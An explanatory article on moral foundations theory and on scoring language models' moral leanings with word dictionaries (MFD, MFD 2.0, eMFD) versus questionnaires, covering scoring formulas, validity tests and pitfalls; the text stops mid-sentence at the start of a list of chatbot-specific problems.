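# Measuring the moral foundations of language models with word dictionaries and questionnaires, and how far the two agree

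## Moral foundations and the two ways of scoring them

Moral foundations theory is a social psychology account of why people agree on some moral questions and disagree on others. It traces moral judgment to five separate kinds of concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists developed the theory to describe people and cultures, but since the early 2020s researchers have also applied it to large language models. These programs, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting one word or part of a word at a time.

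Researchers measure a language model's moral foundations in two ways. They have the model write something and then count, or weight, the moral words in it, or they give it a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people and score the answers. Both methods give one number per foundation, under the same five names, but the two sets of numbers may not measure the same thing.

### The five foundations

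For decades moral psychology followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that morality was fundamentally about justice. Carol Gilligan added care. The anthropologist Richard Shweder, who worked in Bhubaneswar in India, objected that this tradition covered only the concerns most developed in secular Western societies, and that people elsewhere also moralise duty, rank and the sacred. In 2004 Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph compared catalogues of virtues from many cultures with evolutionary accounts of social life, and picked out the concerns that appeared in both. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) compares the foundations to the tongue's few kinds of taste receptor and each culture's morality to a cuisine, since every cuisine has to please the same receptors.

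Violations show the differences best. These five scenes come from a set that Scott Clifford and colleagues wrote for human respondents in 2015, and that Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, later put to chatbots:

- Care: a teenager on the subway chuckles at an amputee.
- Fairness: a student copies a classmate's answers in a final exam.
- Loyalty: an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.
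- Authority: a girl takes the car after her curfew, against her father's orders.
- Purity (some authors write "sanctity"): a man has sex with a frozen chicken, then cooks it for dinner.

Graham and colleagues wrote in their 2013 chapter that the list of foundations was unlikely to survive the next several years unchanged, and they mentioned liberty as a possible sixth. They also stressed that the theory describes what people moralise and does not imply who is right.

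The biggest revision so far concerns fairness. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) splits it into two foundations, equality and proportionality, based on data from 25 populations. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society that supplies most psychology subjects.) If three colleagues share a bonus, equality means giving each a third, while proportionality means giving most of the money to the one who did most of the work. A person can want merit rewarded and still want less inequality, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale.

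Researchers also sort the foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, because they hold groups and institutions together.

*Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) made the theory famous through this grouping. In its first study, 1,613 adults rated how relevant different considerations were to their judgments of right and wrong. Liberals rated care and fairness well above the three binding foundations, while conservatives weighted all five more evenly. The difference was one of degree, since liberals did not on average rate the binding concerns as irrelevant. A second study, of 2,212 Americans, found the same pattern in how strongly people agreed with concrete moral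 statements.

In the third study, volunteers named the sum they would want for doing things such as kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship. As predicted, conservatives asked for much more than liberals to violate the binding foundations. But once the analysis controlled for age, gender, education and religious attendance, they also asked for slightly more to violate care and fairness, which the authors attributed to a general conservative reluctance to trade morals for money.

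The questionnaire result has held up in several replications cited by Atari and colleagues. Their own data refine it by splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. According to the summary in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), liberals scored higher on equality and care, while conservatives scored higher on proportionality and the three binding foundations.

### Are these the right categories?

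The main rival to moral foundations theory holds that all moral judgment rests on perceived harm. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, open with a sentence about a man who intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried. Readers condemn him without knowing what gishing is, because they see an agent deliberately hurting a victim. On this view, conservatives moralise chastity because they believe unchastity does damage, and the foundations are labels for kinds of values, much as genres are labels for kinds of music. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, report twelve studies that support this view. People's assumptions about who is especially vulnerable usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than the foundations did.

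A second complaint is that there may not be five distinct foundations. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* lists studies in which two factors describe the data adequately, and others in which some foundations look like aspects of authoritarianism. But *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* found at least five moralities in data from 30 societies, although individual questions worked differently in different kinds of culture. Atari and colleagues, who include founders of the theory, concede that the five-factor model of the original questionnaire falls short of conventional standards of fit. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* reaches what seems a fair conclusion, that the evidence for five foundations is mixed but there is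 decent evidence that people distinguish harm, fairness and loyalty.

The evolutionary part of the theory doesn't matter for language models. It traces purity to our ancestors' need to avoid disease, and models have no such ancestors. At most, a model has learned how people write about these concerns. The way the theory groups the foundations matters more, because researchers routinely apply the same groups to models, and they fit imperfectly. When Kirgis correlated foundation scores across models, loyalty, authority and purity rose and fell together, as the theory predicts. But care and fairness were not strongly correlated, and care tracked both purity and authority. Kirgis suspects that this reflects companies' wish to limit toxic output whatever their models' other values. Whatever the cause, it isn't safe to assume that a model with a high care score also has a high fairness score.

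### Words, endorsement and behaviour

A phrase like "this model's authority score" can mean three things. *Moral word use* is how much a text uses words linked to a foundation, whatever position the text takes. *Endorsement* is how strongly a respondent says the foundation matters to right and wrong. *Behaviour* is what the respondent does when a case involving the foundation comes up.

An essay against blind obedience may mention authorities, commands, submission and obedient soldiers on every page to argue that decent people should refuse to obey. A program that counts authority words will give it a very high score. The essay's author, asked on a questionnaire whether respect for authority matters to right and wrong, will answer near the bottom of the scale. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how much the essay discusses authority, not how much its author values it. Neither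 score shows whether the author obeys authority in practice, for example by pulling over for a police car.

Real texts produce the same problem. In their fourth study, Graham and colleagues counted moral words in 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, which are conservative. One Unitarian preacher told the congregation to let no church or government authority dictate their beliefs, which added to the authority count. Loyalty words made up 0.52% of the words in the liberal sermons and 0.22% in the conservative ones, the opposite of what they had predicted.

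The researchers took the 23 words and word stems that contributed most to the differences between the two churches, across all five foundations, and extracted all 3,281 uses with the surrounding sentences. Raters who did not know where a passage came from marked it +1 if it supported the foundation, −1 if it rejected it and 0 if it was unclear or irrelevant. On loyalty, the Baptist uses averaged 0.44 and the Unitarian ones 0.26, the reverse of their order by word count. Unitarians said "group" and "individual" more often, but often to defend the individual against the group.

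A later attempt to repeat the sermon result suggests an even wider gap between words and endorsement. Frimer (2019), in *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?*, ran two large replications in religious settings and six extensions to politics, the media and organizations. On average, 30% of the predicted differences replicated, and the effects were 38 times smaller than in the original. In the pooled data, conservatives used slightly more authority and purity words and slightly fewer loyalty words, with no clear difference on care or fairness. The theory's best-known finding is therefore solid in questionnaires but nearly absent in word counts, which is a reason not to assume that the two scores will agree in a language model.

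People's behaviour can also differ from what they endorse. Someone who gives loyalty the highest rating may still pass on a friend's secret. Graham and colleagues call ratings of moral relevance "self-theories", meaning what people believe about their own judgment, which may differ from how they actually judge. The questions are also hypothetical, and the answers have no consequences for the respondent.

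The three are harder to keep apart with a language model, since nearly everything it does is text, including its questionnaire answers, its essays, and its advice to a user who wonders whether to report a colleague. But they come from different requests, and picking "extremely wrong" from a list of options doesn't show what a model will tell that user.

### Why score a model, and what a score is a score of

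Researchers usually measure the moral foundations of language models for a practical reason. People consult chatbots about work, politics and their private lives, so a consistent moral slant in the answers could reach many of them. The foundations correlate with American party politics, so they can describe such a slant in more detail than "left" or "right". Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, give transparency as another reason, because a model's moral tendencies may reveal something about its training text.

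Kirgis tested 21 models, all since superseded. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, the models rated violations of care and fairness as worse, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less bad. For most of the companies, the larger and more capable models differed more from the human average than the smaller ones did.

But what is standing far from the average here, one respondent or a crowd? A person who fills in a questionnaire is one individual with, presumably, one set of views. A language model has a probability for each possible next word, and ordinarily picks among the likely ones partly at random, so the same question can draw different answers. For most models Kirgis therefore asked each question ten times and took the mean. Where the companies disclosed the probabilities, the score was a weighted average of the three likeliest answers,

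$$E = s_1p_1 + s_2p_2 + s_3p_3,$$

where each *s* is a rating from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong") and each *p* the probability that the model gives it.

Suppose a model answers 1 half the time and 3 the other half. Its average score is 2, "somewhat wrong", a rating it never gives. If the model is like an individual who answers inconsistently, averaging reduces the noise. If it is more like a population, the average hides the main finding, that half the population disagrees with the other half. The comparison with people also changes. Almost every individual differs from the national mean, so such a difference isn't a bias in a model treated as an individual, but it is an error in one meant to represent the whole population.

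Some evidence supports treating a model as a crowd of respondents. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing on models, note that telling a model to play a role can change the values it displays, and that sensitivity to wording and context makes it harder to assume a stable trait. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, found that older multilingual models showed different moral leanings in different languages, as if each model were several respondents. These differences did not reliably match those between human cultures, so the responses were not samples of the real populations. On the other hand, the models in Kirgis's study clustered by company, which suggests that something fairly constant remains despite the randomness. The question is unsettled,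 and in practice each researcher answers it by choosing what to average, often without saying so.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists use *reliability* to mean how consistent a measurement's results are when someone repeats it or makes trivial changes to its wording. A treadmill test that rates you fit on Monday and unfit on Tuesday is unreliable. A reliable test can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos heavy.

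*Convergent validity* is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same thing. For example, people who do well on a treadmill fitness test should also do well on a timed run. *Discriminant validity* is the lack of agreement between measures of different things. A fitness score that tracks height and little else lacks it, because the test is mostly measuring height.

*Ecological validity* is how well a test score agrees with behaviour in ordinary use. A treadmill test has it, for example, if people who score well can also carry shopping up four flights of stairs.

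Convergent validity is hard to judge for moral scores because it requires methods that are meant to measure the same thing. If a model's word counts and questionnaire answers give different results for authority, one method may be faulty, or both may work but measure different things, as with the essay on obedience.

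## How a moral dictionary scores a text

A moral dictionary is a list of words, each with a category or a set of numbers beside it, and a program checks every word of a text against the list. Three English lists use the names of the moral foundations: the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), its enlarged successor MFD 2.0, and the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD). Researchers usually score a text with the first two by counting matching words. With the eMFD they average weights, and padding, length and topic affect an average differently from a count.

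### Lists that experts wrote

Graham and colleagues wrote the MFD for their study of sermons. They collected the words by hand from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. Each foundation has a virtue list of words that stand for upholding it and a vice list of words that stand for violating it. The GDELT Project, which runs automatic text analysis on world news, lists eleven categories in the MFD: virtue and vice for each of the five foundations, plus one for morality in general.

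The MFD is small, so a short text can easily contain none of its words. Stecker and Hopp (2025), in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, report that it has 295 words, while Zangari and colleagues report 324, or about 32 per category.

*Other Materials*, the download page on the theory's website, offers the MFD for use with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that reports what proportion of a text falls into each category. The score is

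$$P_c = \frac{m_c}{N},$$

where $m_c$ is the number of words in the text that belong to category $c$ and $N$ is the number of words in the whole text. If a chatbot writes a 200-word answer with three words from the authority virtue list, the answer scores 3/200, or 1.5%, in that category. The 0.52% for loyalty words in the Unitarian sermons was a score of this kind. All the words on a list count equally. If "massacre" and "bruise" are both care vices, each adds exactly 1.

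Jeremy Frimer, who also tried to replicate the sermon result, built MFD 2.0 with Haidt, Graham and others. They chose new "seed" words for each category, then refined and enlarged the lists with word2vec, a program that represents each word as a string of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. According to Provalis Research, which distributes a version for its own text-analysis software, the lists grew from about 32 words each to about 210. Stecker and Hopp report a total of 2,103 words, while Zangari and colleagues report 2,014.

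To test the new lists, Frimer's group had more than 1,000 people from 58 countries write essays of about 100 words, each on one of the ten virtue and vice categories. The group then compared how densely each category's words appeared in essays on that category and in the other essays. The new lists did better on average than the old ones.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) gives sample entries. "Compassion" and "pity" are care virtues, and "harm" and "injured" are care vices. "Respect", "obey" and "honor" are authority virtues, and "disobey" and "chaos" are authority vices. MFD 2.0 has far more words than the MFD, but like the MFD it treats a word as either belonging to a foundation or not, so "honor" counts as an authority word in any context.

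### How the eMFD got its weights

Frederic Hopp and colleagues, who released the eMFD, objected to this logic and to the way experts had chosen the words. Moral foundations theory describes moral judgment as fast and intuitive, but a few specialists had compiled the lists through careful deliberation. A word can also relate to several foundations, or to none, depending on its context. So Hopp's team had a crowd of ordinary readers mark up whole news articles, then derived the word list from their markings.

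The team recruited 854 Americans through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay, aiming to match the country's mix of gender and political affiliation. They assigned each person 15 articles picked at random from a pool of 2,995, plus the same five for everyone. The articles were at least 500 words long and were published between November 2016 and January 2017 by ten outlets, including *The New York Times*, Reuters, Fox News and Breitbart. The team had already removed articles with no MFD words, so the old dictionary still influenced which articles were used to build the new one.

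For each article, an annotator received one randomly chosen foundation and highlighted the parts they thought reflected it. 557 people completed the task and produced 63,958 highlights. They did not rate individual words, though descriptions of the eMFD sometimes say they did. For example, *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (2026), a study of election posts on TikTok and Instagram, describes the participants as rating words on a continuous scale.

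Hopp's team dropped annotators who had spent less than 45 minutes on the site, highlights of fewer than three words, and articles without at least two readers working on different foundations. They also dropped the five articles that everybody had read, because their subject matter would have skewed the results. From the remaining highlights they deleted numbers, punctuation, names of people, organizations and countries, and *stop words* (words such as "the" that carry little meaning of their own). That left 510 annotators, 991 articles and 36,011 highlights containing 15,953 different words.

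Most of those words were too rare to say anything about. Hopp's team kept a word only if it appeared in at least five highlights for some one foundation, and if the annotators working on each foundation had seen it at least ten times. The final dictionary has 3,270 words. Each has five weights, one per foundation:

$$w_f(x) = \frac{h_f(x)}{n_f(x)}.$$

Here $h_f(x)$ is the number of times annotators working on foundation $f$ highlighted the word $x$, and $n_f(x)$ is the number of times those annotators saw it. Without the division, common words would score highest merely because they appear often in news articles.

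Hopp's team explain the rule with a hypothetical example. If annotators working on care saw the word "kill" 500 times and included it in their highlights 400 of those times, its care weight would be 400/500, or 0.8. In the released dictionary, "kill" has a care weight of 0.4, according to *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (2022), so these annotators included it in their highlights less than half the times they saw it.

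The five weights of a word do not add up to 1, because each comes from a different group of readings with its own denominator. A word can therefore have high weights on all five foundations or low weights on all five. This is an advantage over a list that puts "kill" in only one category.

The drawback is that a word gets its weight from the passages around it. A reader who highlights a sentence about a beaten prisoner also highlights every ordinary word in it. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) shows "pocket" and "wing" among the highly weighted words. Neither has much to do with morality, though "wing" may be weighted highly because of articles about left-wing and right-wing politics.

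The eMFD can also place words far from where an expert would. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.6 grouped the eMFD's strongest words into themes. The care themes include "nice", "beautiful" and "improvement", as well as "respect" and "honor", which MFD 2.0 lists under authority. A text that uses "respect" and "honor" often may therefore score high on care with the eMFD and high on authority with MFD 2.0.

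The eMFD gives each word five sentiment values alongside its five weights, in place of separate virtue and vice lists. Hopp's team ran every highlight through VADER, a program that rates the emotional tone of a text from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). A word's sentiment value for a foundation is the average tone of the highlights for that foundation in which it appeared. In the fairy-tale study, "kill" has a sentiment value of −0.69 for care. These values measure tone, although researchers commonly read a negative value as violating the foundation and a positive one as upholding it. An angry defence of a betrayed friend may therefore score negative even though it upholds loyalty.

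The eMFD also has a smaller version, with 689 words, for experiments that show people single words out of context. To make it, Hopp's team assigned each word to the foundation on which it had the highest weight, ran VADER on the word itself to label it a virtue or a vice, and dropped the neutral words. Each word therefore has only one category, as in the older lists, so "we used the eMFD" can refer to two rather different instruments.

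Published sizes for the full dictionary also differ. Zangari and colleagues describe it as 35,985 text samples, which looks like a count of highlights, since it is close to the 36,011 highlights left after cleaning. Stecker and Hopp give 3,207 words, probably with two digits swapped. Cultural Cartography's *emfd_norms*, which documents a copy of the released file, lists 3,270 rows, matching the original figure. Each row has one word, five weights and five sentiment values.

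### From word weights to a text's score

Hopp's team released a free program, eMFDscore, that applies the dictionary. It splits a text into words, puts them in lower case, removes stop words and punctuation, and looks up what remains. Every match yields the word's ten numbers, and at the end the program averages them. The score of a text on foundation $f$ is

$$S_f = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_f(x_i),$$

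where $x_1$ to $x_M$ are the words of the text that the program found in the dictionary. A word that occurs three times counts three times. The database query in the GDELT Project's *A 3.5 Year 634-Million Article Historical Backfile* follows the same rule on a huge scale: it multiplies each word's weight by the number of times the word occurs, adds up the products, and divides by the total number of matches.

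$M$ counts only the matches. The length of the text, $N$ in the older formula, appears nowhere.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about getting rid of mice, and it answers:

*Glue traps kill slowly, and the mice suffer.*

"Kill" has a care weight of 0.40 in the eMFD, and *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* gives 0.32 for "suffer". If we assume for simplicity that the eMFD contains none of the other six words, the text's care score is (0.40 + 0.32)/2 = 0.36. A counting dictionary that lists both words under care would match two of the eight words, a share of 25%.

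Now the chatbot adds some shopping advice:

*Most hardware shops sell box traps for mice.*

If none of these eight words is in either dictionary, the eMFD score stays at 0.36, because neither the sum nor $M$ changes. The share halves to 2/16, or 12.5%.

Then it adds instructions:

*Bring one home, then bring the mouse outside.*

The eMFD includes "bring". Its care weight of 0.10 is invented for this example, but many words in the dictionary are about as bland. The text now has four matches, and the score drops to (0.40 + 0.32 + 0.10 + 0.10)/4 = 0.23. The counting dictionary, which has no entry for "bring", gives 2/24.

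| Text | Words | eMFD matches | eMFD care score | Care words as share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 8 | 2 | 0.36 | 25% |
| First two sentences | 16 | 2 | 0.36 | 12.5% |
| All three sentences | 24 | 4 | 0.23 | 8.3% |

The chatbot's eMFD score fell by more than a third because it used the weakly moral word "bring" twice, even though it retracted nothing it had said about the suffering of mice. If it had given the same advice with "carry" instead, and "carry" were not in the dictionary, the score would still be 0.36.

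The share measures how much of a text consists of care words, while the eMFD average measures how strongly the text's dictionary words lean towards care on average, however much of the text they make up. A model that writes one moral sentence and then three pages of practical advice could keep a high eMFD score if the advice contained no dictionary words that lean only weakly towards care, but in practice three pages will contain some, which lower the average.

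Researchers can recover what the average leaves out by also reporting the density of dictionary words. The GDELT Project's *Extended Moral Foundation Dictionary (eMFD) Added To GCAM!* explains that density is the number of matches divided by the number of words in the article. For the mousetrap answer, it is 25%, then 12.5%, then 16.7%. Multiplying the density by the eMFD score gives the total care weight per word of text, which falls from 0.09 to 0.045 and then to about 0.038. The program reports a similar measure, the ratio of moral to non-moral words. The documentation in sanlab-ntu's *eMFDscore*, a copy of the program's code repository, lists this ratio among the outputs, along with the five foundation scores, the five sentiment scores and the variance of each set.

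Averaging also narrows the spread of scores. The more dictionary words a text contains, the more their strong and weak weights cancel out, and the closer the text comes to a typical score. Stecker and Hopp scored 810 party manifestos with all three dictionaries. The standard deviation of the scores was 93% of their mean for the MFD and 89% for MFD 2.0, but only 19% for the eMFD. The eMFD scores averaged about 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so even a gap of 0.01 between two models could be as large as the usual difference between two manifestos.

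The eMFD also gives a text scores on foundations the text doesn't discuss. If "kill" had an authority weight of 0.20 and "suffer" one of 0.10 (both invented), the first sentence about the traps would score 0.15 on authority. A counting dictionary that doesn't list those words under authority would give it zero. An eMFD authority score above zero is therefore no evidence that a model has written about authority. The order of the five scores within one text can also be misleading. If the dictionary's weights are generally higher for care than for purity, most texts will score higher on care, whatever their subject. Comparing models on the same foundation avoids this problem because the same weights apply to all of them.

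### What a study has to report

Reporting that a study measured moral language with "a moral foundations dictionary" leaves most of the procedure unspecified. Even the dictionary's name may not identify which one the study used. For example, the documentation for *data_dictionary_MFD*, a ready-made file for the programming language R, uses the name Moral Foundations Dictionary and then specifies version 2.0. Someone who loads the file and reports using "the MFD" has used a list roughly seven times as long as the one that name suggests.

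A text's score also depends on how word forms are handled. Many text-analysis programs reduce words to a base form, turning "brought" into "bring". The eMFD has separate entries for the two, with different weights, so the fairy-tale study kept the original word forms.

To score text in other languages, researchers have to translate either the dictionary or the text. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which scored the reasoning of language models in several languages, used a translation model to convert the eMFD word by word. As a check, the study translated the entries back into English and measured how close in meaning they were to the originals, on a scale where 1 is identical. Hindi had the highest score, 0.81, and Arabic the lowest, 0.68. The GDELT Project instead applied the English dictionary to machine translations of its foreign articles, and warned that Hopp's team had neither designed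 nor calibrated it for translated text. A difference between a model's Arabic and English scores could come from the model or from either kind of translation.

Studies should state their scoring rule in full, preferably as a formula. The TikTok and Instagram study added sentiment to the usual eMFD score, so that positive sentiment raised a post's virtue scores and negative sentiment raised its vice scores. This may suit a study of what spreads online, but the scores are not comparable with the usual ones, which are plain averages of the weights. Scores from the older dictionaries are also not comparable across programs. LIWC reports the matching words as a share of the text, while eMFDscore adds 1 for each match and then averages the totals.

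A text's score can also depend on whether researchers score it whole or in pieces. The mousetrap answer gets 0.23 on care when scored whole. Scored separately, its first sentence gets 0.36, its second has no matching words, and its third gets 0.10. The average is 0.15 if the second sentence counts as zero and 0.23 if it is left out. Stecker and Hopp scored each of 961,455 sentences separately before averaging the scores by manifesto, and all three dictionaries gave many zeros.

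Text length should be reported for the same reason. A one-line answer may match only one word in the dictionary, in which case its five scores are that word's five weights. "Kill" alone gives 0.40 on care, but a long essay against killing is unlikely to score that high, because it would also contain hundreds of milder words. Language models differ in how much they write, so a difference in length can look like a moral difference. Asking for answers of similar length helps, as does reporting the number of matches behind each score.

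Finally, a study must state whether the scored text includes the prompt, meaning the question or instructions that the model received. If the user had asked "Do glue traps kill mice?" and the researcher scored the whole conversation, the extra "kill" would raise the care score of the three-sentence answer from 0.23 to 0.26, even though the answer itself was unchanged.

With longer prompts the effect is much worse. If the prompt has $M_p$ matches and a score of $S_p$, and the answer has $M_a$ matches and a score of $S_a$, the combined score is

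$$S = \frac{M_pS_p + M_aS_a}{M_p + M_a}.$$

Scoring a moral dilemma together with the models' answers can hide differences between the models. For example, a long dilemma might have 40 dictionary matches and a care score of 0.20, while two models' answers have ten matches each and care scores of 0.10 and 0.20. With the dilemma included, the scores become 0.18 and 0.20, which shrinks the difference by four fifths. The effect is larger when the answers are shorter, because more of the matches then come from the dilemma.

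Scoring only the response doesn't entirely remove the prompt's influence, because models often restate a question before answering it. *One Model, Many Morals* applied the dictionary separately to the models' reasoning and to the wording of the scenarios. The scenario's score at least shows how much moral vocabulary was already in the question.

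## What a dictionary score can and cannot show

Most of the evidence that eMFD scores are meaningful comes from the team that built the dictionary. *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)* (Hopp, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) reports a test on 1,985 news articles that no annotator had marked up. These came from the same ten outlets and the same three months as the articles used to derive the dictionary's weights, so the dictionary was tested on text similar to what it was built from.

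### The eMFD's own tests

In one test, Hopp and colleagues scored the articles with both the eMFD and MFD 2.0 and correlated the results to see whether the two dictionaries agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

| eMFD score | Correlation with the MFD 2.0 virtue list | Correlation with the MFD 2.0 vice list |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Fairness | 0.43 | 0.35 |
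| Loyalty | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Authority | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Purity | 0.27 | 0.32 |

All ten correlations are positive, but most are modest. A correlation of 0.62 means the two scores share about 38% of their variation, and 0.16 means they share less than 3%. The correlations are low partly because each MFD 2.0 list covers only half of a foundation. In the care row, the eMFD score also appears to follow talk of harm much more closely than talk of kindness, so a chatbot that describes an assault could score higher on care than one that comforts the victim.

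Hopp and colleagues also compared scores with the topics that the GDELT Project assigned to each article. Care scores correlated with the topic of killing at 0.36, fairness scores with legislation at 0.33, authority scores with protests at 0.24 and purity scores with religion at 0.20. These links are sensible, though the topic of terror correlated slightly more with authority scores (0.31) than with care scores (0.26).

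Hopp and colleagues' own figures for killing and wounding don't clearly support their conclusion that the eMFD predicts such topics more accurately than the older dictionaries. The care vice lists of the MFD and MFD 2.0 both correlated with killing at 0.37. Their correlations with wounding were 0.40 and 0.39, compared with 0.28 for the eMFD. Hopp and colleagues count the lower figure in the eMFD's favour because wounding is less serious than killing and the older lists treat the two alike. GDELT assigns topics partly by keyword, so a correlation between topic and score also measures, to some extent, agreement between two word lists.

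The next test used readers' behaviour. Moral language helps articles spread, so a better moral dictionary should better predict how often people share an article on Facebook. Hopp and colleagues excluded articles that nobody had shared and the most shared tenth, leaving 1,607. They measured adjusted R², the proportion of the variation in log-transformed share counts that the scores explain, corrected for the number of predictors. It was 0.029 for the eMFD, 0.008 for the MFD and 0.007 for MFD 2.0. The eMFD explained about four times as much of the variation as the older lists, but still left 97% unexplained.

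The test that comes closest to measuring endorsement compared three outlets. Breitbart, on the far right, scored higher on loyalty and authority, *The Huffington Post* scored higher on care and fairness, and *The New York Times* was more balanced. This is the pattern one would expect from questionnaires. But an outlet's politics is only a stand-in for its writers' values, and Hopp and colleagues call the differences in framing slight. They also had not preregistered any of these analyses, or publicly committed to them in advance.

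The main tests of the eMFD concern what articles are about, who published them and how far they spread. None compares a text's score with its writer's answers to a moral questionnaire. The tests support using the eMFD to measure moral word use in news, but they don't show whether a high authority score is related to how much the writer values authority.

### Results that depend on the dictionary

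The three dictionaries share so few words that they probably don't measure the same thing, so a researcher's choice of dictionary may affect the score. According to *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, the MFD and MFD 2.0 have only 281 words in common, and 89.5% of the eMFD's words appear in neither of them.

Stecker and Hopp checked how much this matters in practice by scoring their 810 party manifestos, in English or English translation, with the three dictionaries and three newer methods. They ranked the manifestos by each method's scores, correlated the rankings, and averaged the correlations over the foundations. The MFD and MFD 2.0 agreed somewhat, as expected, since the second is an enlarged version of the first. The eMFD showed no relationship to either. Its correlations with them were stronger in news articles, perhaps because manifestos are a different kind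 of text, and partly because Stecker and Hopp used a rank correlation that tends to give smaller numbers. Still, Hopp led the team that built the eMFD and had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

They then used 92 manifestos to test whether a party's position on cultural issues, from green and libertarian to traditionalist and nationalist, predicted its moral language. With the eMFD, it mostly did not. More traditionalist parties used less fairness language when measured with the word-count dictionaries, but more when measured with a method that compares sentences to questionnaire items. A researcher who had tried only one of these would have published a clear finding without knowing that another method gave the opposite result.

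Frimer had found the same problem in American politics. In State of the Union addresses, congressional speeches and party platforms, the link between ideology and moral language changed with the dictionary used. Wang and Inbar (2020), in *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites*, cite this among several contradictory results and suggest three explanations. First, word counts are unreliable when the words on the list are rare. Second, many studies cover a single issue, such as abortion, which one side may moralise more than other issues. Third, politicians may change their language as their party gains or loses power.

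To avoid the counting problem, Wang and Inbar used distributed dictionary representations (DDR). This method describes each foundation with a few seed words, uses word2vec to convert the seed words and the text into vectors (lists of numbers), and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. A tweet can therefore score high on fairness without containing any of the seed words. Wang and Inbar applied DDR to 687,360 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2018. Democrats scored 0.19 to 0.39 standard deviations higher than Republicans on all five foundations, for both virtue and vice. On questionnaires, however, conservatives put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity than liberals do.

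Political power seems to explain part of the variation in politicians' moral language. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, Democrats' moral language rose by 0.17 to 0.45 standard deviations, and Republicans' rose less in most categories. In 2.6 million congressional speeches from 1981 to 2017, both parties used more of most kinds of moral language when they were in the minority. Democrats probably had more to complain about after the election, since their values are unlikely to have changed that much in a few weeks.

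However, DDR barely distinguished between foundations in the manifestos Stecker and Hopp studied, where its scores for different foundations mostly correlated at 0.6 to 0.9. The Democrats' lead on every foundation may therefore reflect one general difference in moral language rather than ten separate ones.

### What the scores miss

Some of the reasons for these disagreements are visible in single sentences. Take negation:

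*You should not obey him.*

MFD 2.0 lists "obey" as an authority virtue and the scoring program ignores "not", so advice to obey and advice not to obey get the same authority count. The eMFD's sentiment values don't fix this, because each word keeps the same value in every new text. No experiment is needed to show this limitation, since it follows from scoring words one at a time.

Words with several senses cause a different kind of error:

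*Subversion keeps a record of every change to the code.*

The MFD can count words that have no moral meaning in context. It lists the stem "subver\*" under authority, where the asterisk stands for any ending, so it also matches Subversion, a program for software developers. *Knowledge Graphs meet Moral Values* (Hulpus, Kobbe and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and two others: "fair" can mean a trade fair, and "church\*" matches "Churchill". Even words used in a moral sense can be ambiguous. *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric* found that liberal and conservative politicians attach different meanings to the same moral terms. A "fair" tax, for instance, might be one that reduces inequality or one that lets people keep what they earned.

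Most important for the comparison with questionnaires, a score can reflect a text's topic when the researcher wants its stance:

*Respect for elders holds families together.*

*Respect for elders keeps families silent.*

Both sentences get their authority score from the same words. The sermons showed that this happens in real texts. Hopp and colleagues offer the eMFD's correlations with news topics as validation, but these correlations also show how strongly topic affects the score. The people mentioned in a text can affect it too. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* compared Reddit posts that mention a mother with posts that mention a father. With MFD 2.0, the mother posts scored higher on care and the father posts higher on authority, partly because the dictionary assigns "mother" to care and "father" to authority. A chatbot could therefore give two users identical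 advice and get different moral profiles because one of them had asked about her father.

Short texts can take their whole score from one word:

*I'd refuse.*

The same can happen in longer texts. In one 140-word Reddit post, a dictionary detected authority from the single word "refuse". Hopp and colleagues advise caution with headlines and tweets, and recommend vector methods for them.

They also warn that the eMFD may be less useful for text that differs from news in content or structure. Consider a typical line of technical help:

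*Kill the process, then restart the server.*

The eMFD gives "kill" a high care weight because the weight comes from newspapers, where the word usually means that somebody died. A sentence that uses "kill" in another sense would receive the same weight, though this is an inference from the scoring rule. Hopp and colleagues report that the eMFD generalised well to song lyrics and film scripts, but much of what chatbots write is code, recipes and emails, which are further from news than film scripts are.

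Other habits in chatbot writing could distort a score. The next four problems are inferences from the scoring rule and how chatbots usually write, so their size is uncertain.

The first is echoing. Suppose a user asks whether it would be a betrayal to report his brother to the police, and the model begins:

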